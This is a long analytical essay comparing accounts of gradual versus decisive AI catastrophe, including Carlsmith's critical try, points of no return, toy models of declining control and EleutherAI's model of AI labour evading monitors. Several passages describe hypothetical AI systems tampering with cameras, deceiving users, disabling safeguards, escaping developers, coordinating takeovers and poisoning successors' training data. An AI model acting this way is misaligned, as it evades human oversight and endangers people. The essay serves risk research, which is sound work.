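Carl Shulman, who also studies risks from advanced AI, complained in the same comments that Christiano's wording misled people. A Vox article about the post had described humans becoming irrelevant, with no robot army taking over. Shulman argued that any effective army would be robotic by then, so in a conflict with AI systems, humanity would face military force it couldn't overcome. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important aspect of Part II and that his phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. He still expected humanity to lose before machines could defeat it in a clean war, because there are easier ways to lose.

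Christiano did not expect robot armies to be a short-term concern in Part I, where the only problem is specifying the right goals. Developers could train systems to do whatever they predict will produce videos that people rate as acceptable. Such systems would avoid killing people, and the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong. Shulman reminded Christiano that he had described how such a system might tamper with the camera. Christiano replied that most ways of tampering involve intermediate steps that a weaker AI could recognise as suspicious. Developers could penalise those steps, so he thought this defence would fail only quite late.

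Shulman mainly argued that a world halfway between success and disaster would be unstable. If people have fairly well-aligned AI, they will immediately use it to align later systems better and to undo harms such as manipulation by social media algorithms. If they have lost the power to undo such harms, they will go on to lose nearly all control over the future. The only lasting middle state he could picture was one in which humans kept control in some countries and lost it in others. For example, AI systems might take over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems and robot army stayed under human control.

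Someone objected that a somewhat aligned system might also pursue the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment. People could rely on its solutions if they could check them, but if checking were easy, supervising AI would not have been such a problem. Shulman's argument also assumes that people who can reverse a harm will do so. Governments could have banned leaded petrol decades before they did, and a halfway world could last for as long as people could repair it but didn't.

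Christiano conceded that Part I was misleading about time. He expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before the singularity, a period of extremely rapid technological change, so the stage in which people can't steer society but nothing worse has happened could be brief. He guessed that a robot takeover might follow about a year after things went seriously wrong. He remarked that if somebody has built a Dyson sphere (a vast structure that collects a star's energy) by 2050, it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. He had written about this stage because he thought it included people's last chance to prevent the disaster.

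In the 2021 interview, he guessed that one to five years would pass between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. Gradual accounts seem more hopeful than Yudkowsky's partly because they leave time for trial and error, but this timetable limits that time. If people need six months to notice and replace a bad proxy, they can do it ten times in five years but only twice in one. Two attempts are still better than one, and AI systems may also help people find and repair problems faster.

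### A weakened society and a trigger

Part II depends on AI systems that seek influence. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a sudden break that doesn't require such systems. She contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The decisive hypothesis is that the catastrophe would come from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a misaligned superintelligence seizing the world's resources. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions would weaken society over time until a triggering event caused an irreversible collapse.

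The smaller disruptions are familiar problems such as disinformation, surveillance, hacking and job losses. People who worry about extinction often treat these as a separate subject. Kasirzadeh connects the two subjects because the problems interact. In one of her examples, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. An error can also grow as it passes from one AI system to others that build on its output. Beyond some threshold, a small disturbance can push the whole interconnected system into a different state, as a glass under increasing pressure suddenly shatters.

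Her worked scenario, "the perfect storm MISTER", takes place in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and political resistance has kept governments from paying for an adequate basic income. The richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Forged videos and documents are so common that public debate has almost stopped working, and hackers have assembled networks of household devices that can attack power grids.

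Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too distrustful to work together on restoring order. The crisis also magnifies small faults in the AI systems that support hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

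This story doesn't require an AI system that wants power. People could cause every part of it by misusing ordinary tools, though some of the tools would be highly capable. The trigger doesn't have to be a cyberattack either, since an earthquake or a bank failure might do the same to a society this weak. Most of the danger comes from the earlier decline, though the trigger determines when the collapse happens. Suppose a healthy society has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of meeting a shock it can't survive, and a badly weakened one has a 10 per cent chance. If the weakened society stops one particular attack, it can still expect a fatal shock in about ten years, on average. If it restores its health, it can expect to last about a thousand.

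Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and that COVID-19 quickly turned from a regional outbreak into a global emergency. This supports her claim that trouble would spread, but it doesn't show that the damage would be permanent, and economies and supply chains largely recovered from the pandemic. Connected countries can also help each other, as when undamaged ones send engineers and spare parts to a damaged one. This help is missing in the scenario because nearly everything fails together. That might happen, but it is the step that most needs an argument.

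She also answers the objection that the process is too complicated to predict. She thinks acknowledging the complexity is an advantage, because it can lead people to monitor different sectors, share what they find and look for early warnings. This is sensible advice, and it differs from her recommendation for decisive risks, which is central control of advanced AI development. But she leaves testing and refining the hypothesis to later simulations, and she doesn't estimate where the threshold lies. Until someone does, a government watching the indicators get worse couldn't tell whether the next shock would be fatal.

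### Many possible triggers at once

Marius Hobbhahn's *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025) also describes a fragile world, but one in which almost everybody knows that something terrible could happen. His default story used to be close to Christiano's. He now expects any catastrophe to resemble the tension of the Cold War combined with the confusion that began the First World War.

In his scenario, developers learn to control AI well enough to make it enormously valuable, but not well enough to make superintelligence safe. Moving from that valuable AI to superintelligence takes between six months and three years. During that time, the risks of war, terrorist misuse, a power grab by a company or a country, and an AI takeover all rise. At least one of these happens and does irreversible damage. Each company and government has acted plausibly given its incentives, and each blames somebody else.

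Small failures are common in this world, and some kill people. AI systems regularly try to switch off their safeguards or deceive their users. But none of this is bad enough to justify drastic action, and each system's benefits do outweigh its harms. The critics are worried about the systems that will come next. Hobbhahn thought it extremely unlikely that any company would voluntarily stop, but OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 suggest that companies may react more strongly than he assumed. Those pauses lasted for days or weeks, though, and a rival could easily close a much larger gap in the three years he allows.

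Hobbhahn finds the scenario unsatisfying because it gives him no single problem to work on. Someone could prevent the war, and the terrorist could still cause a catastrophe. The failure is sudden, but nobody can identify the decisive event beforehand.

### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Carlsmith's narrower idea of a critical try helps to sort these stories. It falls when AI systems first have what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to disempower all humans if they tried. From then on, people's safety depends on what the systems choose to do, and no longer on what they are able to do. He distinguishes four kinds of advantage, each with its own first critical try:

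- With a unilateral advantage, one AI agent could take over without help from any other. The critical try comes when such an agent first exists, and it fails if that agent decides to take over.
- With a coordination advantage, a group of AI agents could take over together and is able to coordinate. The try fails only if they all decide to join in.
- With a short-term correlation advantage, humans would lose if enough agents sought power within a short period, even without coordinating. The try fails if something leads them all to do so at about the same time.
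- With a long-term correlation advantage, humans would lose even if those separate attempts were spread over a long period. The try then lasts for years, and it fails if enough agents seek power during that time.

Yudkowsky's examples mostly involve a unilateral advantage. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent one by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single agent, and that they may be able to. How well this works depends partly on what counts as a single agent. Carlsmith treats copies of a system as one agent if they share a history and work towards the same outcome in the world. A million copies spread across a million offices could therefore hold a unilateral advantage, even though each looks like a separate employee.

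A coordination advantage is harder to prevent, because people may need other AI agents to keep a powerful one in check. If a company uses three AI agents to guard against a fourth, the four together may be stronger than everyone else. People might still stop them from coordinating by monitoring all their communications. People could also rely less on agents for defence, for example by using ordinary security software. Carlsmith doubts that either method would work indefinitely against highly superintelligent systems working in ways people can't follow.

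Cutting off communication between agents doesn't prevent a short-term correlation advantage, the kind described in Part II of Christiano's post. A war can give thousands of agents the same opportunity even if they never communicate. One agent's rebellion can also encourage others, who may hope to share the rewards or fear that people will tighten security if the rebellion fails.

### Why a longer period helps

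A long-term correlation advantage sounds closest to gradual failure. Carlsmith considers it more worrying than the short-term kind if it exists, because the systems' choices would not have to be so closely timed. But he thinks people can more easily prevent it, because they would have longer to notice and correct each power grab. If one agent escapes from its developer and another escapes six months later in a different country, people may have dealt with the first before the second gets started. They have much less chance of doing so if the escapes are a few days apart.

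AI agents that could win with attempts spread over ten years could presumably also win if they all acted in the same week. But many groups of agents that could overwhelm people in a week would fail over ten years, because people would stop them one by one. The world would therefore have to be in much worse condition for agents to be able to win gradually than for them to be able to win all at once.

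How much worse things get depends on how quickly people respond. The average number of agents at large equals the number of escapes per year multiplied by the average number of years it takes to contain each one. With two escapes a year and two months to contain each, one agent is at large about a third of the time, if the escapes don't overlap. With 20 escapes a year and a year to contain each, about 20 are at large at any moment. They could help one another, or keep investigators too busy to deal with new cases. Carlsmith's reason for optimism therefore depends on how well people can still correct problems.

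It is also hard to say when the critical try begins. Carlsmith points out that even a single AI system would have some probability of succeeding at a takeover, and that each system in a series might have a better chance than the last. The boundary is even less clear with many systems over many years, because people would be relying on thousands of separate choices, none of which would determine the outcome alone.

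### Losing control without anyone taking it

As Carlsmith defines it, even the long-term kind requires AI agents to seek power in problematic ways, but gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, does not. Suppose that one AI system assesses taxes, another decides which soldiers to promote, and a third writes most of the news. Each does what its owners ask, and none would resist being switched off by them. The government slowly stops needing its citizens, and they lose their influence over it. These systems probably could not disempower humanity "if they tried", and the example does not require that they could. They may therefore never have a decisive strategic advantage, in which case there would be no critical try in Carlsmith's narrower sense.

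Counting ordinary competition as power-seeking would make the definition too broad. An automated company does gain power when it wins customers and lobbies for lower taxes, but so do companies run by people, and every successful business would then count as attempting a takeover. The broader definition would also obscure what is distinctive about the thesis.

One reader replied to Carlsmith that the main concern should be humans losing control, whether or not any AI gains it. He suggested that in the most likely near-term failure, better AI first favours arrangements in which people have little meaningful control, and AI systems gain a decisive advantage only later, as a result. If he is right, someone watching for the first system that could take over would notice the problem only after people had already lost much of their control.

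If Davidson is right that the gradual disempowerment thesis often relies on misaligned AI, such systems could easily take over a world that had handed them control of its taxes, promotions and news, with or without a plan. Gradual disempowerment could then lead to a long-term correlation advantage without being one itself. Under Carlsmith's broader definition, each of those handovers could count as a critical try.

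### The accounts compared

Researchers were already comparing such stories in June 2021, when the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* appeared. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it predates today's AI agents and Kulveit and colleagues' thesis.

The accounts differ more in what makes the damage permanent than in speed. The last column of the table below uses the broad sense of "critical try" because several accounts have no critical try in the narrower sense.

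| Account | Is there a trigger? | Must an AI seek power? | Do earlier failures teach anything? | Where would the critical try fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* | Yes, running a dangerously capable system | Usually | Yes, but he doubts it is enough | At the first run above the dangerous level |
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | No | No | Yes, until repairs become too complicated for people | Somewhere before people lose the ability to repair their proxies |
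| *What failure looks like*, Part II | Yes, such as a war or a cyberattack | Yes, many systems | Partly, but fixing small failures can leave the motive in place | When society first relies on systems whose joint failure it couldn't survive |
| Part II without an overt catastrophe | No, an ignored order only reveals the loss | Yes | Perhaps little, since the systems may appear to work | At some earlier handover of armies or government offices |
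| Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis | Yes, such as an attack on power grids | No | Yes, if people connect harms in different sectors | At whichever step leaves society unable to survive the next shock |
| *Catastrophe through Chaos* | Yes, any of several | No, a war or misuse would be enough | Yes, but no failure seems to justify drastic action | Probably during the move to superintelligence |
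| Gradual disempowerment | No | No | Yes, but acting on the lessons may cost too much | At no obvious step, though perhaps at a handover that people can't reverse |

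## Points of no return in a slow process

In several of these accounts, people lose the power to prevent a catastrophe some time before it happens. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that anyone trying to prevent an AI takeover should plan around that earlier date, which he called the point of no return.

### The date that matters

Kokotajlo defined the point of no return as the day when people working to reduce the risk from AI can no longer reduce it significantly. He had often argued to people choosing careers that this day could come before AI takes over. Someone who expects a takeover in 2040 might think she will have six years to use a qualification she finishes in 2034. But if the point of no return comes in 2032, she will finish two years too late.

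In one of his examples, a developer has built a superhuman AI system and still keeps it isolated, but nobody knows how to align it. Rivals will soon build and release their own versions, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. The rivals' systems might take years to conquer the world, but people could oppose them only by releasing another misaligned system.

In another example, the AI systems are all weaker and narrower, and they are spreading through the economy. Their abilities are improving much faster than the methods for keeping them safe. They also make so much money that political opposition blocks attempts to slow their development or keep them out of positions of power. People who want these limits wish they had built a political movement earlier, when they had fewer opponents.

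In his remaining example, AI is good at persuasion but not very capable otherwise. Persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI developers to take the risk seriously. The leading political factions have better tools than the people worried about AI because they have more money and data. The worried people may also have started to quarrel, or become worse at working out what is true.

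In the last two examples, people lose influence for political reasons while they can still physically switch the systems off. *AI Timelines and Points of no return* (2025) calls this a "soft" point of no return, when people could turn AI off in theory but no longer have the geopolitical will. A reader objected that political will comes and goes, so its absence today doesn't rule out a return. The author replied that the term meant a stage at which AI interests have captured institutions so thoroughly that no independent will to govern is left. That answers the objection, but it makes a soft point of no return very hard to identify, because a government that won't act this year looks much like one that will never act again.

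### The ball and the net

In a later discussion of Kokotajlo's post, Zack Davis accepted that people have to intervene before an outcome happens, but objected to treating the point of no return as a fact about the world. The moment when it becomes too late to stop a falling ball from hitting the ground depends on what people can use to stop it. If the ball is dropped from a great height and we ignore air resistance, it gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second. A net that can hold it at up to 49 metres per second works for the first five seconds, and a net that can hold it at twice that speed works for ten. It would therefore make no sense to use the point of no return to decide how strong a net to buy.

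Davis also doubted that influence over AI would run out at any identifiable time. In Davis's view, pessimists about alignment should think they have already lost most of their influence gradually. They lost some when OpenAI started, some in 1960 when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't set aside his other work to focus on alignment, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Historians could date an AI takeover, but where they placed the point of no return would depend on which alternative histories they compared with the real one.

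Kokotajlo agreed with nearly all of this. He replied that the "we" in his definition already referred to a particular person or group with some influence today, and that he had meant a loss relative to that influence. Influence that people lost in 1960 therefore doesn't count, and the point of no return comes when they have lost most of what they have now. His original post had also allowed that people might lose control over several years, or might have started losing it already. He offered to describe the single date as a simplified model if he revised the post, though he thought most readers had understood it that way.

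Another participant took Davis's point to its extreme. There is hardly ever a point of no return if we count everything people could conceivably do, because somebody "could" always type in the code for a safe superintelligence. But if we count only what one voter can do by writing letters, the point may have passed years ago. Anyone who claims it is too late, or that there is still time, therefore has to say for what. For example, it might be too late to get fifty AI companies to sign an agreement but not too late for five governments to pass a law.

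Influence doesn't have to decline steadily, either. A reader pointed out that people today have more influence over events but can't tell where they are heading, whereas later they may understand the problem well enough to help. A group that keeps half its political influence but learns which safety measures work might achieve more than it could have before.

### A model of declining control

Davis is right that the date depends on the remedy, but influence can still decline in different patterns. An invented model illustrates how a slow process can have a threshold. Its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and aren't estimates of anything in the real world.

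Let *x* be the share of control over society that people retain, between 0 and 1, and let *t* be time in years. Suppose that

dx/dt = 0.4·x(1 − x) − d

where *d* is the control people lose each year by delegating to AI, and the first term is correction, the control they win back. Correction is small when *x* is close to 1, because people have little to win back. It is also small when *x* is close to 0, because they need some control in order to regain more. It is largest at *x* = 0.5, where it reaches 0.1 a year.

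If *d* is 0.064, correction matches the loss at two levels of control, 0.8 and 0.2. A society that starts above 0.2 settles at 0.8. Below 0.2, people lose control faster than they can win it back, and it falls to zero. A society at 0.8 could therefore recover from a crisis that reduced control by 0.5, to 0.3, but not from one that reduced it by 0.65, to 0.15.

As *d* rises, the resting level and the collapse level move towards each other. They are 0.6 and 0.4 when *d* is 0.096, and meet at 0.5 when *d* is 0.1. When *d* is above 0.1, the loss is larger than the correction at every level, so control has no resting level.

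If *d* rises from 0.064 to 0.101 and stays there, control takes about 141 years to fall from 0.8 to 0.2, but only about 3 more to reach zero. It falls by about 0.033 in the first year and then slows. It stays between 0.6 and 0.4 for about 111 of the 141 years, and near 0.5 it falls by only 0.001 a year. Somebody who measured it during those decades could reasonably conclude that it had stabilised.

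The decisive change can therefore be nearly invisible. If *d* were 0.099, only 0.002 a year lower than in this society, control would fall from 0.8 to 0.6 in about 19 years instead of about 15, so the two societies would look much alike for a long time. But the society with the lower *d* settles at 0.55, while this one loses all control. People in both could notice that they had lost a quarter of their control within two decades, but they couldn't tell from this whether it would settle at a lower level or disappear.

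The point of no return also depends on the remedy. The table shows the society where *d* is 0.101, with years counted from when control stood at 0.8. Each row assumes that people cut *d* to a lower value at once and keep it there.

| New value of *d* | Rescues any *x* above | Works until about year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.099 | 0.45 | 110 |
| 0.096 | 0.40 | 126 |
| 0.064 | 0.20 | 141 |
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 143 |
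| 0 | 0 | 144 |

A tiny cut in *d* would save this society in year 100, but by year 130 it needs a much larger one. Cutting *d* to 0.03 instead of 0.064 extends the deadline for acting by only about two years, because the last part of the fall is so fast.

Real remedies also take time to adopt. If people need five years to agree on a cut to 0.064 and carry it out, they have to start while control is still about 0.32. With control at 0.25, the remedy would still work if it took effect that day, but it would be too late to start preparing it.

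A process of pure decay has no such threshold. Suppose people lose 5 per cent of their remaining control each year and never win any back, so that dx/dt = −0.05x. Control then halves about every 14 years. If people stop the loss, they keep whatever they have left, whether they stop in year 10 or year 100. They keep less the longer they wait, but there is no last year in which stopping works. A deadline exists only if they choose a minimum, such as 0.3, and say that it is too late once control has fallen below it. Starting from 0.8, that would happen after about 20 years, but the process itself does not change at that point.

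The two models differ because in the first, people need control to regain it. That seems plausible for institutions. A regulator with no experienced staff will find it hard to recruit and train new ones, and a parliament that has lost its power to inspect AI systems may not be able to vote to restore it. The evidence on whether people can still correct failures somewhat supports this assumption, but nobody has measured how quickly that ability weakens. If it weakens only slightly, society may be closer to pure decay, where starting late does harm but doesn't prevent recovery.

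### EleutherAI's model

*Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026), from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, gives estimates for a related process. David Johnston was the main author, with substantial help from AI models. He modelled the AI labour that goes into building the next generation of AI, dividing that labour into cooperative and uncooperative work.

Work counts as uncooperative if a thorough enough later audit would flag it as misbehaviour and if it tends to produce more of the same in later systems. For example, an AI agent might prepare training data that makes the next model harder to inspect and more likely to do the same. Such work starts by accident, through what Johnston calls leakage, when human developers or cooperative AI systems make mistakes.

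Developers and cooperative AI systems also build monitoring, which finds some of the misbehaviour so that they can fix it. Two things make monitoring harder. Uncooperative systems work on evading it, and AI systems become larger and stranger as they do more of the work, which makes them harder to inspect even when they aren't hiding anything. In the central equation, the uncooperative share *u* moves towards the uncooperative share of newly produced AI labour:

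u′ = γ(Fᵤ/F − u), with Fᵤ = (1 − O)(L + k·u)

Here γ sets how quickly new systems replace old ones, *F* is all new production, and *Fᵤ* is the uncooperative part of it. *O* is the share of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed, *L* is leakage, and *k* measures how well uncooperative work reproduces compared with cooperative work. If *u* rises, evasion improves, *O* falls, and more uncooperative work gets through. The rate *u′* is measured against the growth of AI labour instead of calendar time, so fast and slow AI progress go through the same stages at different speeds.

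Johnston estimated that developers observe misbehaviour in about 2.5 per cent of tasks. He assumed they catch half of it, which puts the true share at 5 per cent. His other central estimates include leakage of about 6 per cent, equal reproduction for the two kinds of work, and an AI labour force that doubles every five months.

With these values, the uncooperative share eventually settles at about 25 per cent. It crosses 10 per cent, which he somewhat arbitrarily treats as the start of high risk, about 1.4 years after AI starts contributing as much as people do to building AI. Nothing special happens when AI catches up, so he concludes that developers would have to manage the handover continuously rather than prepare for a single event.

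Tripling monitoring or halving leakage would keep the share below 10 per cent. So would fixing known problems about six times faster. But even extremely fast repairs could only reduce the share to about 8 per cent, because developers can't fix problems they haven't found.

A lower initial share of uncooperative work doesn't improve the eventual outcome on Johnston's central path, which converges to the same level. In the invented model of control, however, a society's starting level can determine whether it recovers or collapses. Johnston's results depend more on how fast people find and fix problems than on how many they start with, so people might still recover if they later improved those rates. But he doesn't trust his model once uncooperative work rivals cooperative work, which is when it matters most whether recovery is still possible.

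He also drew many combinations of parameters from wide ranges to see whether observed misbehaviour could serve as a warning. In 35 per cent of these simulated futures the outcome was good, meaning that the uncooperative share stayed below 10 per cent in the long run. Outcomes were good in 60 per cent of the futures where observed misbehaviour was no higher than today when AI caught up with people, and in 29 per cent of those where it was higher. The same test was more informative once AI labour had reached five times human labour, when the figures were 79 per cent and 22 per cent.

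Tracking observed misbehaviour is useful but can't certify safety. For every good path in the sample, Johnston found a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely. Some bad paths were easier to recognise. By the time AI caught up with people, observed misbehaviour on about a third of all the paths already differed from that on every good path by more than one percentage point.

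Sudden failures were generally easier to see. When a large amount of uncooperative work appears at once, observed misbehaviour rises at first because the AIs need time to develop new ways of evading monitors. When he compared such a jump with a gradual decline that ended in the same near-total takeover, the gradual decline produced no obvious warning. However, this result assumes that developers start out catching only about 7 per cent of misbehaviour. He considers 30 to 90 per cent plausible, so by his own estimates a slow failure is unlikely to stay this well hidden.

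The estimates rest on little evidence. The assumption that developers catch half of all misbehaviour is based partly on laboratory tests, in which monitors caught between 30 and 90 per cent of agents with hidden side tasks, and on figures from cybersecurity, where organisations detect about 43 per cent of intrusions themselves. Johnston also assumes that all misbehaviour reproduces itself, which he acknowledges isn't true today. If only a tenth of it did, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5 per cent instead of 25 per cent.

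He also holds most of the rates constant and assumes that nobody responds to bad news by spending more on safety, although AI companies did respond to some bad news in 2026. But letting leakage and reproduction vary over time lowered the share of simulated futures that ended well from 35 per cent to between 20 and 29 per cent, depending on the size of the swings. He presents the work as a proof of concept for an early-warning system. He suggests that people might adapt it to gradual disempowerment, but he hasn't done so. A company's AI researchers could be perfectly cooperative while its customers lost their political influence.

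### Warning signs before a threshold

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for warnings that don't require a detailed model. One is "critical slowing down", in which a system close to a threshold often recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Suppose a minor scandal pushes a society in the invented model of control slightly below its resting level. The society recovers half the loss in about 3 years if *d* is 0.064, about 9 years if *d* is 0.096, and about 17 years if *d* is 0.099.

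Slow recovery also makes the system swing more widely, because new disturbances add to old ones that have not yet faded. For random disturbances of the same size, the variance of *x* is about three times as large when *d* is 0.096 as when it is 0.064. Each year's value resembles the previous year's more closely as well. An observer could look for these changes without knowing *d* or the equation.

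Warning signals have worked in some experiments. Over three years, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake to change its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. In 2011 they reported that warning signals had appeared more than a year before the change was complete. In a later experiment, Michael Pace and colleagues added nutrients to a lake until the warning statistics crossed limits they had set in advance, and then stopped. The algae declined, while a large bloom developed in another lake where they kept adding nutrients. This result shows that people can sometimes act on such a warning in time.

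Evidence from past climates is mixed. Vasilis Dakos and colleagues reported in 2008 that slower fluctuations had preceded eight ancient climate shifts. But Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfús Johnsen found no such warning before the abrupt warmings of the last ice age, and argued that random fluctuations had triggered them. A random fluctuation can push a system across a threshold even if nothing has weakened the system beforehand. In the invented model, a sudden crisis that removed 0.65 of a healthy society's control would come without this warning.

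False alarms are also common. Variance can rise because the disturbances have become larger, even though the system recovers as well as ever. Studying only past collapses can also make the signals look more reliable than they are. In 2012, Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that sometimes collapsed by chance. Among those that collapsed, the usual statistics too often suggested an approaching threshold. Researchers therefore need to check how often the same signals appear in systems that don't collapse.

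Even a real warning may be little help in predicting when the collapse will come. In 2023, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used such signals to estimate that a major system of Atlantic Ocean currents would collapse around the middle of this century. Other researchers then showed that other reasonable data and assumptions could move the estimated date by thousands of years.

Slowing recovery would be harder to detect in human influence than in a lake. The ecologists could take readings every day, while statistics about government and the economy often appear once a year. If a society takes nine years to recover from a disturbance, researchers need several decades of records to show that recovery has slowed, and AI might change the society completely in five years. A large, quick increase in delegation to AI could also carry the society past the threshold before any slowing showed up in the data.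 Observers would then see human control declining, but it would no longer have a stable level to return to.

### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements for tracking gradual disempowerment. For the economy, they want statistics that separate AI's share of GDP from the shares of labour and capital. They also suggest recording how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems and how much money these systems spend without supervision.

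Their cultural measures include the share of widely consumed content that people still create, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI systems are. They would also test whether AI systems can move people emotionally, write persuasively or invent new ideologies. For politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it. They would also track how much courts, policymakers and security services use AI, and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

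Most of these would show how much people have delegated or how much influence they have left. That would be valuable, but it wouldn't reveal a threshold. In the invented model, a society at *x* = 0.5 could be recovering towards 0.8 or sliding towards zero. Several readings would show the direction, but not whether a decline would stop. To predict that, researchers would also need to know how strongly people can correct the loss, and how this changes as they lose more.

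Kulveit and colleagues recognise the gap and want research to find such thresholds. They call for early-warning indicators of dangerous feedback loops but don't specify any. They also note that researchers often have no external reference point for judging how well a social system serves people. If every comparable country has automated its courts, for example, researchers would struggle to tell what a human-run court would have decided.

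Their measure of whether democratic mechanisms still work comes closest, because researchers could use it to time recovery. Suppose researchers record how long a welfare office takes to correct faulty automated decisions after a court orders it to. If the average time rose from 4 months to 7 and then to 15, people might be losing their ability to correct such mistakes. But the delays could also come from more cases or a smaller budget, so researchers would have to compare the office with others that used less AI.

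Governments could also test particular remedies. A tax office might switch off its AI systems for a week every year and see how much of the work its staff could still do. If they completed 80 per cent one year and 30 per cent three years later, the office would know that going back to human work was becoming less realistic. It might still be able to switch to another AI supplier or train more staff, and it could test those remedies separately. Such tests could show that a remedy people were counting on was about to stop working, though they wouldn't locate a single point of no return for society.

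## Whether a harmful series must contain a decisive step

If a tax office discovers in a yearly test that it can no longer work without AI, it still doesn't know which earlier handover cost it that ability. Someone who believes in a critical try can reply that there must have been one, whether or not anybody can find it. The argument has three premises:

- When people start delegating to AI, they could still recover any influence they lose.
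- At the end of a gradual failure, they can't.
- Only a finite number of steps lie between the beginning and the end.

If a series of harmful steps leaves people unable to recover, there must be a first step after which recovery is impossible, because the steps come in order. That first step is the decisive one. If this argument works, gradual failure still contains a critical try, although the slow pace hides it.

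### What the premises leave open

People could plausibly recover at the start. But as with Davis's falling ball, when it becomes too late depends on the remedy, so the argument gives a different decisive step for each remedy. To get a single decisive step, its defender has to consider the strongest remedy that people could really use.

Gradual accounts end with people unable to recover, but this may mean only that recovery is very unlikely, which is weaker than the argument requires. Suppose each of 100 steps removes 3 per cent of the remaining chance of recovery. The chance falls from 100 per cent to just under 5 per cent but never reaches zero, so no step makes recovery impossible. As in the earlier model of pure decay, there is a cut-off only if people choose one.

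The number of steps is surely finite if a step is a decision by a company or a government. But people also lose skills between decisions. If their control declines smoothly from 0.8 to 0.1, it still crosses a boundary at 0.2 at some moment, but no company or government has to make a decision at that moment. A country might become unable to run its power grid by hand on the day an elderly engineer retires, years after the last decision to automate. The argument shows at most that society's condition changes at some point, not that a decision changes it.

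### Where "recoverable" ends

The argument has the same form as the sorites paradox, usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. If so, a million grains aren't a heap either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) also gives a "line-drawing" version, which concludes that some particular grain must make the difference, since one grain isn't a heap and a million grains are. Few people believe in such a grain, so the matching conclusion about recovery deserves some suspicion.

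"Recoverable" is vague in much the same way as "heap". Nobody has settled how much influence people would have to regain, or how soon, to count as having recovered. Philosophers disagree about what vagueness is, and their theories have different implications for the critical try.

Timothy Williamson defends the epistemic view, on which vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. On this view, a gradual catastrophe has a last recoverable stage, and the step that ends it is decisive. Williamson also thinks that knowledge requires a margin for error, so people can know that a vague word applies to something only if it also applies to very similar things. At the last recoverable stage, one more small step would make recovery impossible, so nobody at that stage can know that recovery is still possible or that the next step is decisive.

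What fixes the boundary also matters. Williamson thinks the boundary of a vague word depends on how people use the word, in a way too complicated to work out. Gunnemyr (2021) explains in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* that Williamson contrasts such words with words like "gold", whose meaning nature helps to fix. What gold is would not change if people became slightly more likely to mistake fool's gold for it. "Recoverable" could be either kind of word. In the invented model of declining control, a society just above the threshold recovers and one just below it collapses, whatever anyone calls them. If control simply decays instead, crossing the boundary may change only which word applies.

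Supervaluationists think that vagueness arises because people have never decided exactly what a word means. They count a sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words exact. Suppose people could regain control within 10 years after any step up to 400, within 50 years after any step up to 600, and within 200 years after any step up to 700. If "recoverable" can acceptably be defined using any of these periods, the first unrecoverable step is 401, 601 or 701, depending on the definition. Supervaluationists would count "some step is decisive" as true because it is true on every definition, although no particular step is decisive on all of them.

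Critics find this odd, because when a claim that something exists is true, some particular example normally makes it true. Here, a warning to take care at the decisive step would apply to no particular step. The definitions would still be useful, since recovery is possible under all of them up to step 400 and under none of them after step 700.

On degree theories, a statement can be partly true, with a truth value between 0 and 1. Suppose the value of "people can still recover" falls evenly from 1 to 0 over 1,000 steps. On one common version of the theory, the claim "if people can recover before this step, they can recover after it" has a value of 0.999 for every step. Each claim is almost completely true, but the thousand shortfalls of 0.001 add up to a total loss. No step is decisive, and people would do better to ask how much of their ability to recover they are willing to lose.

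Degree theories need to justify their numbers, and it is hard to see what would make a society 0.62 recoverable rather than 0.58. Some societies may not be comparable at all. One might have honest courts but no engineers who understand its systems, and another the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar problem in deciding which of two reddish patches is redder when they differ in both hue and brightness.

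Gunnemyr finds that the epistemic view and supervaluationism both imply a sharp boundary in cases like this. Three-valued logic, which adds "indefinite" to true and false, implies two, one at each end of the indefinite range. But he stresses that these boundaries are in people's concepts and need not match anything perceptible. The same reasoning would show that a growing child becomes tall at an exact height, yet nobody concludes that something important happens to the child then. The logical argument therefore gives little reason to expect a dangerous threshold. To find out whether one exists, people would have to study how institutions lose and regain their abilities.

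Some of the uncertainty would remain even then. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes borderline cases that better evidence could settle from those that no inquiry could settle. A ministry can find out whether it could train replacement staff within five years, but evidence may never settle whether people who direct a tenth of all spending still "control" the economy.

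### Harm in small steps

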